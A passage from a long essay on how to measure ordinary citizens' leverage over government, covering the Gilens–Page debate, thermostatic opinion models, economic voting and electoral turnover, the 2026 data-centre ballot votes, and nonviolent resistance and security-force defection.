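In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014), average citizens' support for a policy seems to matter a lot when analysed alone, but the effect almost vanishes once the model includes the preferences of economic elites and interest groups. With the other two groups' preferences held neutral, a proposal had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption if a fifth of the elite supported it and 45 per cent if four fifths did. The chance stayed near 30 per cent whether few or most average citizens were in favour.

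Business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect of unions and other membership organisations, mainly because more of them took sides. Individually, a business group had about as much effect as a membership group. The count excludes any influence that businesses have without lobbying.

Even proposals with strong support from both the elite and interest groups passed only 56 per cent of the time, because the American system makes change easy to block. All three measures together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

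The "elite" in these data are people at the 90th percentile of household income, which was only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn roughly that much, as Enns (2026) notes in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*. Gilens and Page defend their choice with a 2011 survey in which the opinions of the top 2 per cent of earners were much closer to those of the top 10 per cent than to the average respondent's. They also argue that an imperfect stand-in should understate the elite's influence. That may be true, but the data can't show what billionaires wanted or whether they got it.

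### When the rich and the middle disagree

Suppose a government decides on 100 proposals, and rich and middle-income citizens agree about 90 of them. On those 90, the government would make the same decisions whichever group it followed, so only the other ten can show whom it follows. If the rich get their way on six of the ten, that could easily be luck. Deciding those ten by coin toss would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in four.

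The real figures are close to this. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 90 per cent of them. The table shows what happened to the 185 proposals on which they disagreed.

| | Only the middle in favour | Only the rich in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 20 | 40 |
| Not adopted | 58 | 67 |
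| Adoption rate | 26% | 37% |

When the rich and the middle class disagreed about a proposal, the rich won 98 times and the middle class won 87 times, counting a proposal's failure as a win for the group that opposed it. The middle class's 47 per cent success rate is hard to reconcile with the popular belief that the rich always win. Bashir (2015) found the same rate.

But counting wins makes the middle look stronger than it was. The middle opposed change in most of these disagreements, which is the easier side to be on, and 67 of its 87 wins came when a proposal failed. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted 60 of the 185 proposals at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87. In fact, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87. The rich therefore did somewhat better than chance, but not nearly well enough to dominate.

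Counting majorities also ignores their size. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) repeats a point from a book by Gilens, that a policy with 51 per cent support is different from one with 75 per cent. Branham and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of support matters. Even when majorities of both the rich and the middle class favoured a proposal, it was about ten percentage points more likely to pass if support was higher among the rich.

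If middle-income voters do have so little influence, their agreement with the rich could explain why they tolerate it. Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that they mostly get what they want anyway, even on issues where the two groups' levels of support differ. In one of his invented examples, 72 per cent of the middle and 60 per cent of the rich want more money for schools, while 52 per cent of the middle and 40 per cent of the rich want a higher minimum wage. The middle supports both policies more strongly, but both groups favour schools over the minimum wage, so a government that could do only one would choose schools whichever group it listened to.

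Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that getting the policies you want is different from influencing policy, a distinction he and Page had already drawn. He also found that the affluent were twice as likely as people with middle incomes to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns answered that this comparison used only about 5 per cent of the data, and that giving the middle-income group the same success rate would have changed about 20 policy outcomes in more than two decades.

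Enns may be right about how satisfied voters should be, but Gilens's distinction between getting a policy through influence and getting it by coincidence is more important for measuring leverage. A citizen who gets the policy she wants only because richer people want it too has no leverage, and she may not find this out until they want something different.

### Can the regression separate them?

When two groups' opinions rise and fall together, a regression has little information about which one matters. With two explanatory variables, a correlation of $r$ between them multiplies the margin of error on each coefficient by

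$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

The correlation between support among the middle and support among the elite is 0.94, which makes the margins of error almost three times as wide as they would be if the two were uncorrelated.

Gilens and Page thought part of this correlation was an artefact. A slanted question, for example, can push both groups' answers in the same direction. They estimated that such shared errors accounted for 17 per cent of the overlap, and removing them lowered the correlation to 0.78. The near-zero coefficient for average citizens comes from the corrected data. Without the correction, the regression gave results that Gilens and Page considered implausible.

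Bashir tested whether the method could miss real influence. He simulated data in which the median citizen had a true coefficient of 0.41, and more than a fifth of his simulations produced an estimate close to zero. Gilens reran the simulation and found that Bashir had kept only about 5 per cent of his simulated datasets, those whose simple links between opinion and policy resembled the real ones. This filter selected datasets in which average citizens happened to appear to have little influence. When Gilens removed it, along with a step that converted the outcomes to yes or no, fewer than 1 per cent of simulations gave an estimate near zero.

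Gilens had the stronger argument, because a high correlation makes estimates less precise but does not push them towards zero. However, his defence assumes that he and Page corrected the survey errors properly. Enns found in 2026 that the results change greatly with the size of the correction, and he thinks theirs was almost certainly too large. Nobody knows the right size, so the figure of 0.03 is much less certain than its published margin of error suggests.

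### Simpson's paradox

Gilens had earlier tried to get round the correlation by using only proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. The results also suggested that the government ignored everyone but the affluent, and other researchers copied the method. Enns argues that it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data. The table gives an invented example.

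| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rich like it more) | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B (rich like it more) | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C (poor like it more) | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| D (poor like it more) | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Proposal B has 20 points more support among the poor than proposal A, and its chance of adoption is 10 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But across all four proposals, the poor's support seems to make no difference, because the average chance of adoption is 35 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of poor people are in favour.

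Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. Once he accounted for the fact that proposals the affluent liked more were adopted more often, the estimated effect of support at the 10th income percentile rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while the effect at the 90th fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

This does not prove that the poor have influence, because the figures in the table also fit a government that ignores the poor and adopts policies with a probability of 10 per cent plus half the rich's level of support. In Enns's own simulations, the corrected method also made a government appear to respond to both groups when it responded to only one. He concludes that Gilens's data can't show whose opinion influences policy.

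The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion, since proposals that the affluent like more than others do are still more likely to pass. Enns replied that this was a strange sort of advantage. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare. A better chance of passing would not have helped the 83 per cent of affluent people who didn't support it. He suspects that organised interests or the very rich may be responsible for the pattern. That would be worse for ordinary citizens than Gilens's original finding, and these data can't rule it out.

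Enns also compared the influence of the public as a whole with that of interest groups, which is easier to separate because the groups' positions are almost unrelated to public opinion. Policy followed public opinion at least as strongly as it followed business groups. This is good evidence against the idea that lobbyists decide everything, but weaker evidence about the influence of ordinary people, because the public's overall opinion has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the affluent. If the government listened only to the affluent, the public as a whole would still appear to have influence.

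### Newer data and other countries

Gilens's main data end in 2002. *Race, Responsiveness and Representation in US Lawmaking* (2025) uses nearly 20 years of answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey of Americans' views that includes questions on actual bills before Congress. Grossmann summarises it in *Which groups win policy under each party?* as showing that different groups get the policies they want under Democrats and Republicans. If so, averages over several decades may considerably understate electoral influence, because voters can change which group wins by changing the party in power.

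Updating Gilens's data by hand would be slow, since he and his assistants spent many hours searching news reports and government records to find out what had happened to each proposal. Language models could now do much of this, but people would still have to decide whether a weakened law counts as adoption. Gilens left such cases out.

European researchers have copied his approach, partly to see whether America's expensive election campaigns explain his results. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer studied Germany, where parties rely much less on rich donors, and still found that the federal government's decisions between 1980 and 2013 followed the opinions of better-off people, not those of the poor. Wouter Schakel found a similar gap in the Netherlands, and Ruben Mathisen found one in Norway. Several of these researchers joined Mikael Persson to compare Germany, the Netherlands,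 Norway and Sweden, and found that the affluent were better represented in all four countries, under both left-wing and right-wing governments.

Donations therefore can't be the whole explanation. Members of parliament tend to be well-educated professionals, and poorer people vote less, so politicians may favour the affluent without anyone paying them to.

Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared how often different income groups got the policies they wanted across a much wider range of countries, and found that the rich had only a slight edge. The European pattern is therefore similar to the American one, with large differences between groups in regressions and small ones in counts of wins. Enns's objections also apply to several of the European studies, which either used only proposals with a gap in support or included the gap in the equation. His reanalysis used American data, so the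 European results might not change in the same way.

Other researchers compare taxes and benefits with each class's economic interests instead of its survey answers. Some find that policy in rich democracies largely serves the middle class, and has continued to do so as incomes have become more unequal. This fits the observation that many middle-income households receive more from the state than they pay, but it doesn't show whether they get these benefits through their own influence.

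### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien, one of Branham's co-authors, developed a different method in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). It follows opinion and policy on one subject over many years. In this model, people ask for more of something when they have too little and for less when they have too much, much as a thermostat turns the heating on and off. The basic equation is

$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

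where $P^*_t$ is the amount of spending the public wants in year $t$, $P_t$ is the amount it gets, and $R_t$ is how much more it would like. Surveys rarely ask people for an ideal budget, but they do ask whether the government spends too little or too much. Researchers therefore estimate two equations, which in simplified form are

$$R_t = a + b\,P_t + c\,W_t$$

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = d + g\,R_t$$

Here $W_t$ stands for events that change what people want, such as a military threat. If the public notices what the government does, $b$ is negative, because more spending reduces the demand for more. If the government follows the public, $g$ is positive.

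Suppose people want defence spending of 100 and get 80. With $g$ at 0.5 and $d$ at zero, the government closes half the gap each year. If the public notices the increases in full, the gap falls from 20 to 10, then to 5, and is below 1 after five years. With $g$ at 0.1, the gap is still about 12 after five years.

American opinion on defence spending changed in much this way. In 1980 more than half of Americans told surveyors the country spent too little on it. By the middle of the decade, after Ronald Reagan's military build-up, fewer than one in five said so. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found similar patterns in Canada and Britain, though they were stronger for some kinds of spending than others. The model doesn't fit questions such as women's equality, on which opinion has moved mostly in one direction for decades.

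A fall in $g$ would mean that the government had become slower to act on what the public wants, as one would expect if politicians had less to lose by ignoring voters. But $g$ could also fall because the government had run out of money, or because politicians had started acting before changes in opinion appeared in the polls.

If $b$ moved towards zero, the public would be reacting less to what the government did. People might have lost interest, or they might no longer be able to tell who is responsible for what. Soroka and Wlezien found weaker public reactions in areas where several levels of government share the work. A government has little reason to keep following public opinion if the public isn't paying attention, so a weaker $b$ could be an early warning even while $g$ stays high. The experiments on taxation suggest that $b$ might weaken if people stopped paying tax out of their earnings.

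The thermostatic model shows whether opinion moved before policy did. It is less useful for separating the influence of rich and poor, because their opinions about spending tend to move in parallel over time. Even when opinion moves first, it may not have caused the policy change. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 alarmed both the public and Congress, and Congress might have raised defence spending even if no voter had asked for it.

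### Coincidence and influence

The king with the gold mine would score high on any measure of agreement between policy and opinion, because his subjects' support strongly predicted what he built.

Governments can also change opinion to match their policies. In field experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler, American state legislators sent constituents letters explaining where they stood on an issue. Constituents often moved towards the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little reason for it. Politicians who are good at this could score well on measures of responsiveness by persuading people to support policies they already planned. Gilens and Page suggest that attempts by interest groups and policymakers to shape opinion might help explain why the public and the elite agree so often.

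The choice of survey questions also limits what these measures can detect. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals that somebody prominent has already made. If powerful people kept an idea out of public debate, pollsters would probably never ask about it, and the government's failure to adopt it would not lower the government's responsiveness score.

These problems would be worse in a country that was coming to depend less on its citizens. Its government might continue popular policies out of habit, or because they cost little, and policy would still closely match public opinion. But rich and middle-income Americans might not continue to agree as much as they did in Gilens's data, where both groups included many people who lived on wages. If automation left one group living on profits and the other on benefits, they would have more to disagree about, and researchers could better tell which group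 the government followed. Researchers would still need many policy questions to detect a modest change.

Better evidence of influence comes from cases where only citizens' power or politicians' information changes. In 2008 Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted, so at least some politicians act on public opinion when they know what it is.

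The economist Thomas Fujiwara studied how electronic voting changed citizens' power in Brazil. Until the 1990s, Brazilians voted on paper ballots that people with little schooling found hard to fill in, and officials rejected many of them as invalid. Electronic voting machines, which showed photographs of the candidates, greatly reduced the number of invalid votes. Because larger municipalities got the machines first, Fujiwara could compare states where they had reached different shares of voters. As more poor people's votes counted, states spent more on public health care, which poor people use most, and fewer mothers with little education had underweight babies.

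## Election losses and economic voting as measures of accountability

Brazil's politicians paid more attention to poorer people once those people's votes counted, because politicians who lose votes can lose their jobs. Political scientists use the term retrospective voting for when people judge a government by its record and keep or remove it accordingly. This can make a government accountable even if voters have no opinion on most policies. Researchers measure retrospective voting by counting how often governments lose elections and by estimating how many votes the party in power loses when the economy is bad.

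The threat of removal disciplines a government only if voters can tell how things are going, know whom to blame and have somebody else to vote for. Suppose a government values staying in office at 100 and the trouble it would save by neglecting the hospitals at 10. There is a 50 per cent chance that voters notice the neglect, a 50 per cent chance that they then blame the government, and a 50 per cent chance that they then trust the opposition enough to switch. Neglect therefore carries a 12.5 per cent risk of defeat, an expected loss of 12.5, so the government looks after the hospitals. If voters are just as angry but the opposition falls apart, and the last chance drops to 30 per cent, the expected loss is only 7.5 and the government does better by neglecting the hospitals.

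### How often governments lose

The turnover rate is the share of elections that the governing party or candidate loses. In *Electoral Turnovers*, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2024) distinguish electoral turnovers, in which the incumbent fails to come first, from executive turnovers, in which a new party takes over the government. Spain had only an electoral turnover in 2023, when the governing Socialists came second but stayed in office with the support of smaller parties.

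Incumbents lost only 21 per cent of elections between 1788 and 2008, and a smaller share before the last decades of the twentieth century. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election, according to Przeworski (2014). Countries that had such transfers took nine elections on average to reach the first, another 3.4 to reach the second and another 2.3 to reach the third.

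Przeworski argues that rulers will risk defeat only if they expect to survive it. A Polish communist reformer told him that winning or losing mattered less than "what we would lose". Every peaceful handover gives the next loser more reason to trust the winner. In *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, Przeworski (2021) counts 423 periods of regular elections since 1820, of which 214 broke down before any government had lost an election and left office. None of the 18 periods with more than six handovers broke down.

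This supports the objection from the vote. If losers leave because they trust the other side to do the same, elections might still hold governments accountable even when the state no longer needs its citizens' work. But a long record of losers leaving doesn't guarantee that the next one will. In Przeworski's model, the chance of a constitutional breakdown in the United States in 2020 was about one in a billion. The system held, but the president refused to concede and a crowd invaded Congress. In a theory Przeworski developed with two colleagues, a losing party resists when defeat would leave it worse off than a violent conflict would. A government that needed fewer people to put down resistance would have less to lose from conflict, so its dependence on citizens could also affect whether it accepts defeat.

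Voters can have power even where governments rarely lose elections, because a government that fears defeat may govern well enough to avoid it. The Botswana Democratic Party won every election for nearly 60 years, then lost in 2024 and handed over power. A measure based only on election losses would have grouped Botswana with one-party states for most of that time.

### The economic vote

Economic voting is the link between economic conditions and the governing party's vote. One of the simplest estimates comes from Hibbs (2009), in *The Economy, the War in Iraq and the 2004 Presidential Election*, which covers the 14 American presidential elections from 1952 to 2004:

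$$V = 46.2 + 3.61\,R - 0.307\,F$$

Here $V$ is the governing party's percentage of the votes cast for the two main parties. $R$ is the average annual growth in real disposable income per head (income after taxes and benefits, adjusted for inflation) over the presidential term, with more weight on recent months. $F$ is American military deaths, in thousands, in wars the United States entered by choice, such as Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

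In George W. Bush's first term, $R$ was 1.72 and $F$ was 1.13. The equation gives 46.2 + 6.2 − 0.3, or about 52.1 per cent, and Bush got 51.2. Without a war, a governing party needs income growth of a little over 1 per cent a year to win half the vote.

The equation is less impressive as a forecast. *Obama's Reelection Prospects under "Bread and Peace" Voting* (Hibbs 2012) predicted a vote share of 47.2 per cent for Barack Obama, according to Reason's *"Bread and Peace" Model Predicts Obama Loss*. He won about 52 per cent. Fourteen elections are enough to show that income matters, but too few to estimate its effect precisely.

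### Who gets the blame

Researchers long struggled to find a consistent pattern of economic voting across countries. In 1993 G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten suggested that this was because voters in some countries can't tell who is responsible. They sorted governments in 19 industrial democracies by what they called clarity of responsibility. Clarity is high when one disciplined party has a majority, and low when several parties share power or the opposition controls the upper house or important committees. Economic conditions affected the governing parties' vote where clarity was high and had little effect where it was low. In *A cross-national analysis of economic voting* (2002), Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka added that clarity changes within a country over time, so the same voters may hold one government to account but not the next.

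Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson analysed more than 160 surveys from rich democracies in *The Economic Vote* (2008). When people's view of the economy worsened by one step, for example from "the same" to "worse", the chief executive's party typically lost about five percentage points of support, though this varied widely between countries. Duch and Stevenson argue that voters treat the economy as evidence of the government's competence, and give it less weight where world markets drive the results. If foreign AI companies caused most of a country's growth and layoffs, voters might reasonably stop judging their government by either, and the government would have less reason to manage automation well.

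### Do voters punish the right things?

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that retrospective voting gives citizens much control. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they find that American presidential elections depend heavily on income growth in roughly the six months before the vote and hardly at all on growth earlier in the term. They also find that voters punish governments for droughts and floods. By their estimate, Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916 because sharks had killed four people in the state that summer.

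If voters have such short memories, a government can neglect them for three years and pay them in the fourth. In 1972 Social Security pensions rose by 20 per cent, and the larger cheques arrived in October, a month before Richard Nixon's re-election. A government that paid most of the electorate a basic income could do the same on a much bigger scale.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall cast doubt on the shark result when they examined fatal shark attacks throughout American history and found little evidence that they affected presidential elections. The finding about short memories is stronger, though Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz showed that this bias may be correctable. In their survey experiments, people wanted to judge the whole term but relied on the election year because they knew more about it. Most of the bias disappeared when the researchers gave them figures for the whole term in a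 convenient form.

Hibbs's estimates also suggest that voters have longer memories. Growth a year before the election counts about 70 per cent as much as growth at the election, although the margin of error runs from roughly 40 to 100 per cent. In the same model, voters assign blame for wars rather sensibly. Deaths in Korea lost the Democrats, who had sent the troops, an estimated nine points in 1952, while Dwight Eisenhower, who inherited the war, was not penalised in 1956. But there have been too few such wars to put much weight on this result.

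Removing a government may help the economy even when the government was merely unlucky. Marx and colleagues compared elections that challengers narrowly won with elections they narrowly lost, using data from 1946 to 2018. A narrow defeat for the incumbent improved the country's later economic performance by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly through lower inflation and more trade. The effect on growth in GDP per head was close to zero. The results largely held when world oil prices, which governments could not have controlled, had moved against the incumbent.

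### Partisan loyalty

Economic voting requires people who are willing to switch parties. After Donald Trump won in November 2016, but before he took office, the share of Republicans who told Gallup that the economy was getting better jumped from 16 to 49 per cent within about a week, while the share of Democrats fell from 61 to 46. Such voters adjust their view of the economy to fit their party, instead of choosing a party based on the economy.

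Christopher Ellis and Joseph Ura found that the economic vote in American national elections weakened as the parties moved apart. Kathleen Donovan and colleagues found a similar decline in the link between the economy and presidents' approval ratings. Both findings are consistent with the growth in partisan hostility that Przeworski describes. In 1960, about one in twenty partisans would have been displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. By 2010, a third of Democrats and half of Republicans would have been.

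Although economic voting has weakened in the United States, the party in the White House still lost the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. When two loyal blocs are almost equal in size, a few voters who switch can decide the result. A president therefore loses fewer votes by governing badly but may still lose office, so turnover and economic voting need separate measures.

### The elections of 2024 to 2026

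In 2024, every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, according to figures cited by Voice of America. Prices had risen sharply, and Pew Research Center's *Global Elections in 2024* found that a median of 64 per cent of adults in 34 countries thought their economy was in bad shape. Fortune (2024) reported a count by the political scientist Steven Levitsky that voters in Western democracies had removed incumbents in 40 of 54 elections since 2020.

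Carothers (2024), in *Three Conclusions From the Global Year of Elections*, thinks people exaggerated the pattern of incumbent defeats. Incumbents or their chosen successors won in Mexico, Indonesia, Taiwan, Ireland and several other countries, while ruling parties in India, Japan and South Africa lost ground but stayed in power. Anti-incumbent voting was also not new, since Latin America's incumbents had lost all but one presidential election between 2018 and 2023. These results are compatible with widespread vote losses because a party can lose votes and stay in office, but the loss of office matters more for measuring accountability.

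Governing parties had mixed results in 2025. Bolivia's fell from 75 seats to two in the lower house, according to Latinoamérica21, and Honduras's came third in the presidential race. Incumbents won most African elections, according to Michigan State University, though some of those elections were hardly open. Australia's Labor government increased its share of the vote, the first government there to do so after one term since the Second World War, according to The Japan Times (2025). Canada's Liberals also won an election they had seemed certain to lose.

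The University of Melbourne's *Like Canada, Australia has rejected Trump's disruption* attributes both results largely to Trump. Achen and Bartels could count this as voters rewarding governments for an event beyond their control. Voters could also have made a sensible judgement about who would handle Trump best, and the vote totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress. This is weaker evidence of how voters judged President Trump's record than it appears, because his party was likely to lose some seats however he governed. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ten Elections to Watch in 2026* notes that the president's party had gained House seats in only two of the previous 15 midterm elections and lost 24 on average. The result also reduces clarity of responsibility, because a Republican president and a Democratic Congress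 can blame each other until 2028.

### When output grows and household income doesn't

Many forecasters measure the economy by output, such as GDP. The economist Ray Fair does this in his model of American elections, while Hibbs uses disposable income. Output and disposable income usually rise together, but automation could cause them to diverge.

Suppose output per head grows by 4 per cent a year but disposable income per head grows by only 0.5 per cent, because most of the gains stay in companies or go abroad. Hibbs's equation predicts that the government will lose with 48 per cent of the vote. An analyst who assumed that household incomes had grown as fast as output would have predicted almost 61 per cent. Voters would be punishing the government for their own stagnant incomes, but the analyst might conclude that they had become irrational or too partisan to notice a boom.

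Average disposable income can also mislead. If nine households stay on $50,000 and a tenth goes from $150,000 to $210,000, average income rises by 10 per cent even though nine of the ten households gain nothing. To find out whether economic voting survives automation, researchers will need the income of the typical household. They should also separate wages from benefits, because a government can raise benefits just before an election much more easily than it can raise wages.

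### Turnover without control

Voters can throw out one government after another without getting different policies. In Peru the governing party failed to keep the presidency in 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021. Ollanta Humala won in 2011 after a career of attacking the country's free-market model, then largely kept it. Julio Velarde ran the central bank throughout. Many Peruvians may have been glad of the low inflation, but the turnover rate doesn't show whether they wanted to keep the model or wanted a different one and never got it.

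A high rate of election losses can therefore be a sign of frustration. In a year when voters removed an unusual number of governments, a median of 54 per cent of adults in 31 countries told the Pew surveys they were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working. Large shares in many countries also felt they had little or no influence on politics.

Peru is not typical, though. Marx and colleagues found that, on average, narrow defeats of incumbents led to larger changes in how far the government intervened in the economy and to less perceived corruption. To tell whether election losses in a particular country reflect voters' control over government or only their frustration with it, researchers need to follow what happens after the handover, including whether the new government acts on the complaint that brought it to power.

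### The data-centre ballots

Some American voters decided an AI question directly, rather than through politicians, on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes worries about electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds anger about pollution.

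The voters had leverage because AI companies need land and permits. They withheld both at a time when the largest technology firms were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on construction. The vote decided the matter directly, so researchers don't have to infer the voters' influence from a correlation between polls and laws.

Local ballot measures are weak evidence of citizens' influence over national policy. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, towns and other general-purpose local governments, and such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong. A company that loses in one town can apply in another. None of the measures decided how fast companies develop AI, who receives the profits or how the government taxes them.

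Even state policy is harder for voters to change. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Democrats in Texas campaigned against data centres and won. Senator-elect James Talarico called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion. But as a US senator, he will have no vote on state taxes. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, can't repeal the exemption without the state legislature.

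## Mass protest and the loyalty of security forces

An election can remove a government only if the government accepts the result. In September 2000 the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, lost an election and tried to stay in office. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal produced about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. The government sent police to break the strike, but the police gave up when thousands of people came to support the miners. On 5 October huge crowds converged on Belgrade, police there ignored an order to fire, and Milošević conceded the next day. Some officers later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

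The size of the protests made repression harder, because clearing a capital city takes far more police than arresting a hundred demonstrators. The strike threatened the power supply. When the police then disobeyed orders, Milošević had no way to end either the protests or the strike. Political scientists use the term "defection" for soldiers, police or officials refusing to carry out orders against protesters.

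### What the campaign data count

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) contains the best-known data on such uprisings. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won large concessions but missed their main aim counted as limited successes. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, used a stricter limit of one year from the campaign's peak. In data up to 2019, 51 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeded.

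The data leave out movements for reform, such as the American civil rights movement. They would also leave out the British poll tax revolt, because the people who refused to pay wanted to end a tax rather than overthrow the state. The figures are therefore of little use for understanding protest in settled democracies, where most protesters want changes short of revolution.

Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their data probably overrepresent successful campaigns, because historians tend to overlook movements that governments crushed early. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, calls this a streetlight effect, meaning that researchers look where evidence is easiest to find. If 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns include 53 successes, adding about 100 overlooked failures would lower the success rate to 26 per cent. The data also miss failed armed revolts, because their main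 source for armed revolts includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, made the argument for nonviolent resistance famous. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reran the book's analysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found that the book misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data don't support a strong general advantage for nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a paper from August in which they call the evidence "surprisingly strong".

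This dispute is mostly about whether peaceful protest works better than armed revolt. It matters less for measuring leverage because, whichever side is right, dozens of unarmed campaigns have achieved their aims.

### How much difference defection makes

Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in the execution of a government's orders as defections, not individual desertions. They estimated that among nonviolent campaigns, defection by the security forces multiplied the odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, by 46. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every four failures, a 20 per cent chance, campaigns with defections would succeed 46 times for every four failures, a 92 per cent chance.

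The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, and Stephan and Chenoweth say their method can't establish cause. They recorded any defection up to the end of a campaign, so some soldiers may have defected when the ruler was already certain to fall. Large-scale defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns. The rest succeeded without them, sometimes because civil servants or other civilians stopped cooperating, as in several of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989.

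Stephan and Chenoweth also expected peaceful campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did not find that violence against peaceful protesters tended to help the protesters' cause by provoking outrage.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

In the data up to 2006, no government survived a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5 per cent of the population. Activists have turned this figure into a target, which in the United States would mean nearly 12 million people.

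In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) describes the 3.5% rule as "a tendency, rather than a law". Most successful movements never reached the threshold, and those that did had usually spent years organising first. A movement may also grow because people can see it is about to win.

Bahrain's uprising failed although over 6 per cent of the population took part. In *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (Krugman, 2025), Chenoweth said that Saudi Arabia sent troops because of worries that Bahrain's own forces might defect. Foreign soldiers are less likely to have relatives among the protesters. Chenoweth's other exception is a rebellion in Brunei in the 1960s that involved about 4 per cent of the population, but the rebels were armed, so it is a poor test of a rule about peaceful protest.

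### The decline since 2010

Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. Harvard Magazine repeated the 34 per cent figure in 2025, but the published data still end in 2019, and Chenoweth gives no release date for a version that runs to 2021. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard, says that since 2010 governments have defeated about 90 per cent of movements that demand democracy.

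The newest test, *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026), uses a different set of campaigns to estimate how much mass protest raised an autocracy's chance of becoming an electoral democracy. Earlier studies mostly assumed that this effect was constant over time. Dahl and colleagues let it vary between 1900 and 2019 and found a clear effect only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, peaking in the late 1990s.

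If Dahl and colleagues are right, the 1990s are a misleading baseline, because protest had seldom led to democracy before then either. But they also found that for most of the twentieth century mass protest made an autocrat more likely to lose power, even if another autocrat took over. They could no longer detect that effect after 2010. This change is more worrying for citizens' leverage, because a ruler who fears removal has a reason to make concessions even if he never intends to hold an election. But the period after 2010 is short, so they could have missed a modest effect.

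### Why protest might have become less effective

In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the falling success rate of nonviolent movements mainly on changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Social media made it easy to gather a large crowd without building an organisation that could plan a strike or negotiate. The share of nonviolent movements with a violent fringe rose from about a third to more than half, which gave governments an excuse for harsher repression.

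Average crowds could have shrunk partly because organising became easier. People started 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade. If many of the extra campaigns were small ones that nobody would have launched before the internet, both average participation and the success rate would fall even if large campaigns were as effective as before. Dahl and colleagues found that differences in movements' characteristics, their locations and governments' use of repression did not match the changes in effectiveness over time.

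Governments have also learned from earlier uprisings. They purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, train soldiers and police not to sympathise with crowds, and bring in help from abroad, as Kazakhstan did with Russian troops. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth now considers falling defection rates especially important. Governments don't seem to be winning through mass killing. In a study summarised by Peace Science Digest, Chenoweth found that mass killings had become less frequent, although 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had met some lethal violence, up from 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006.

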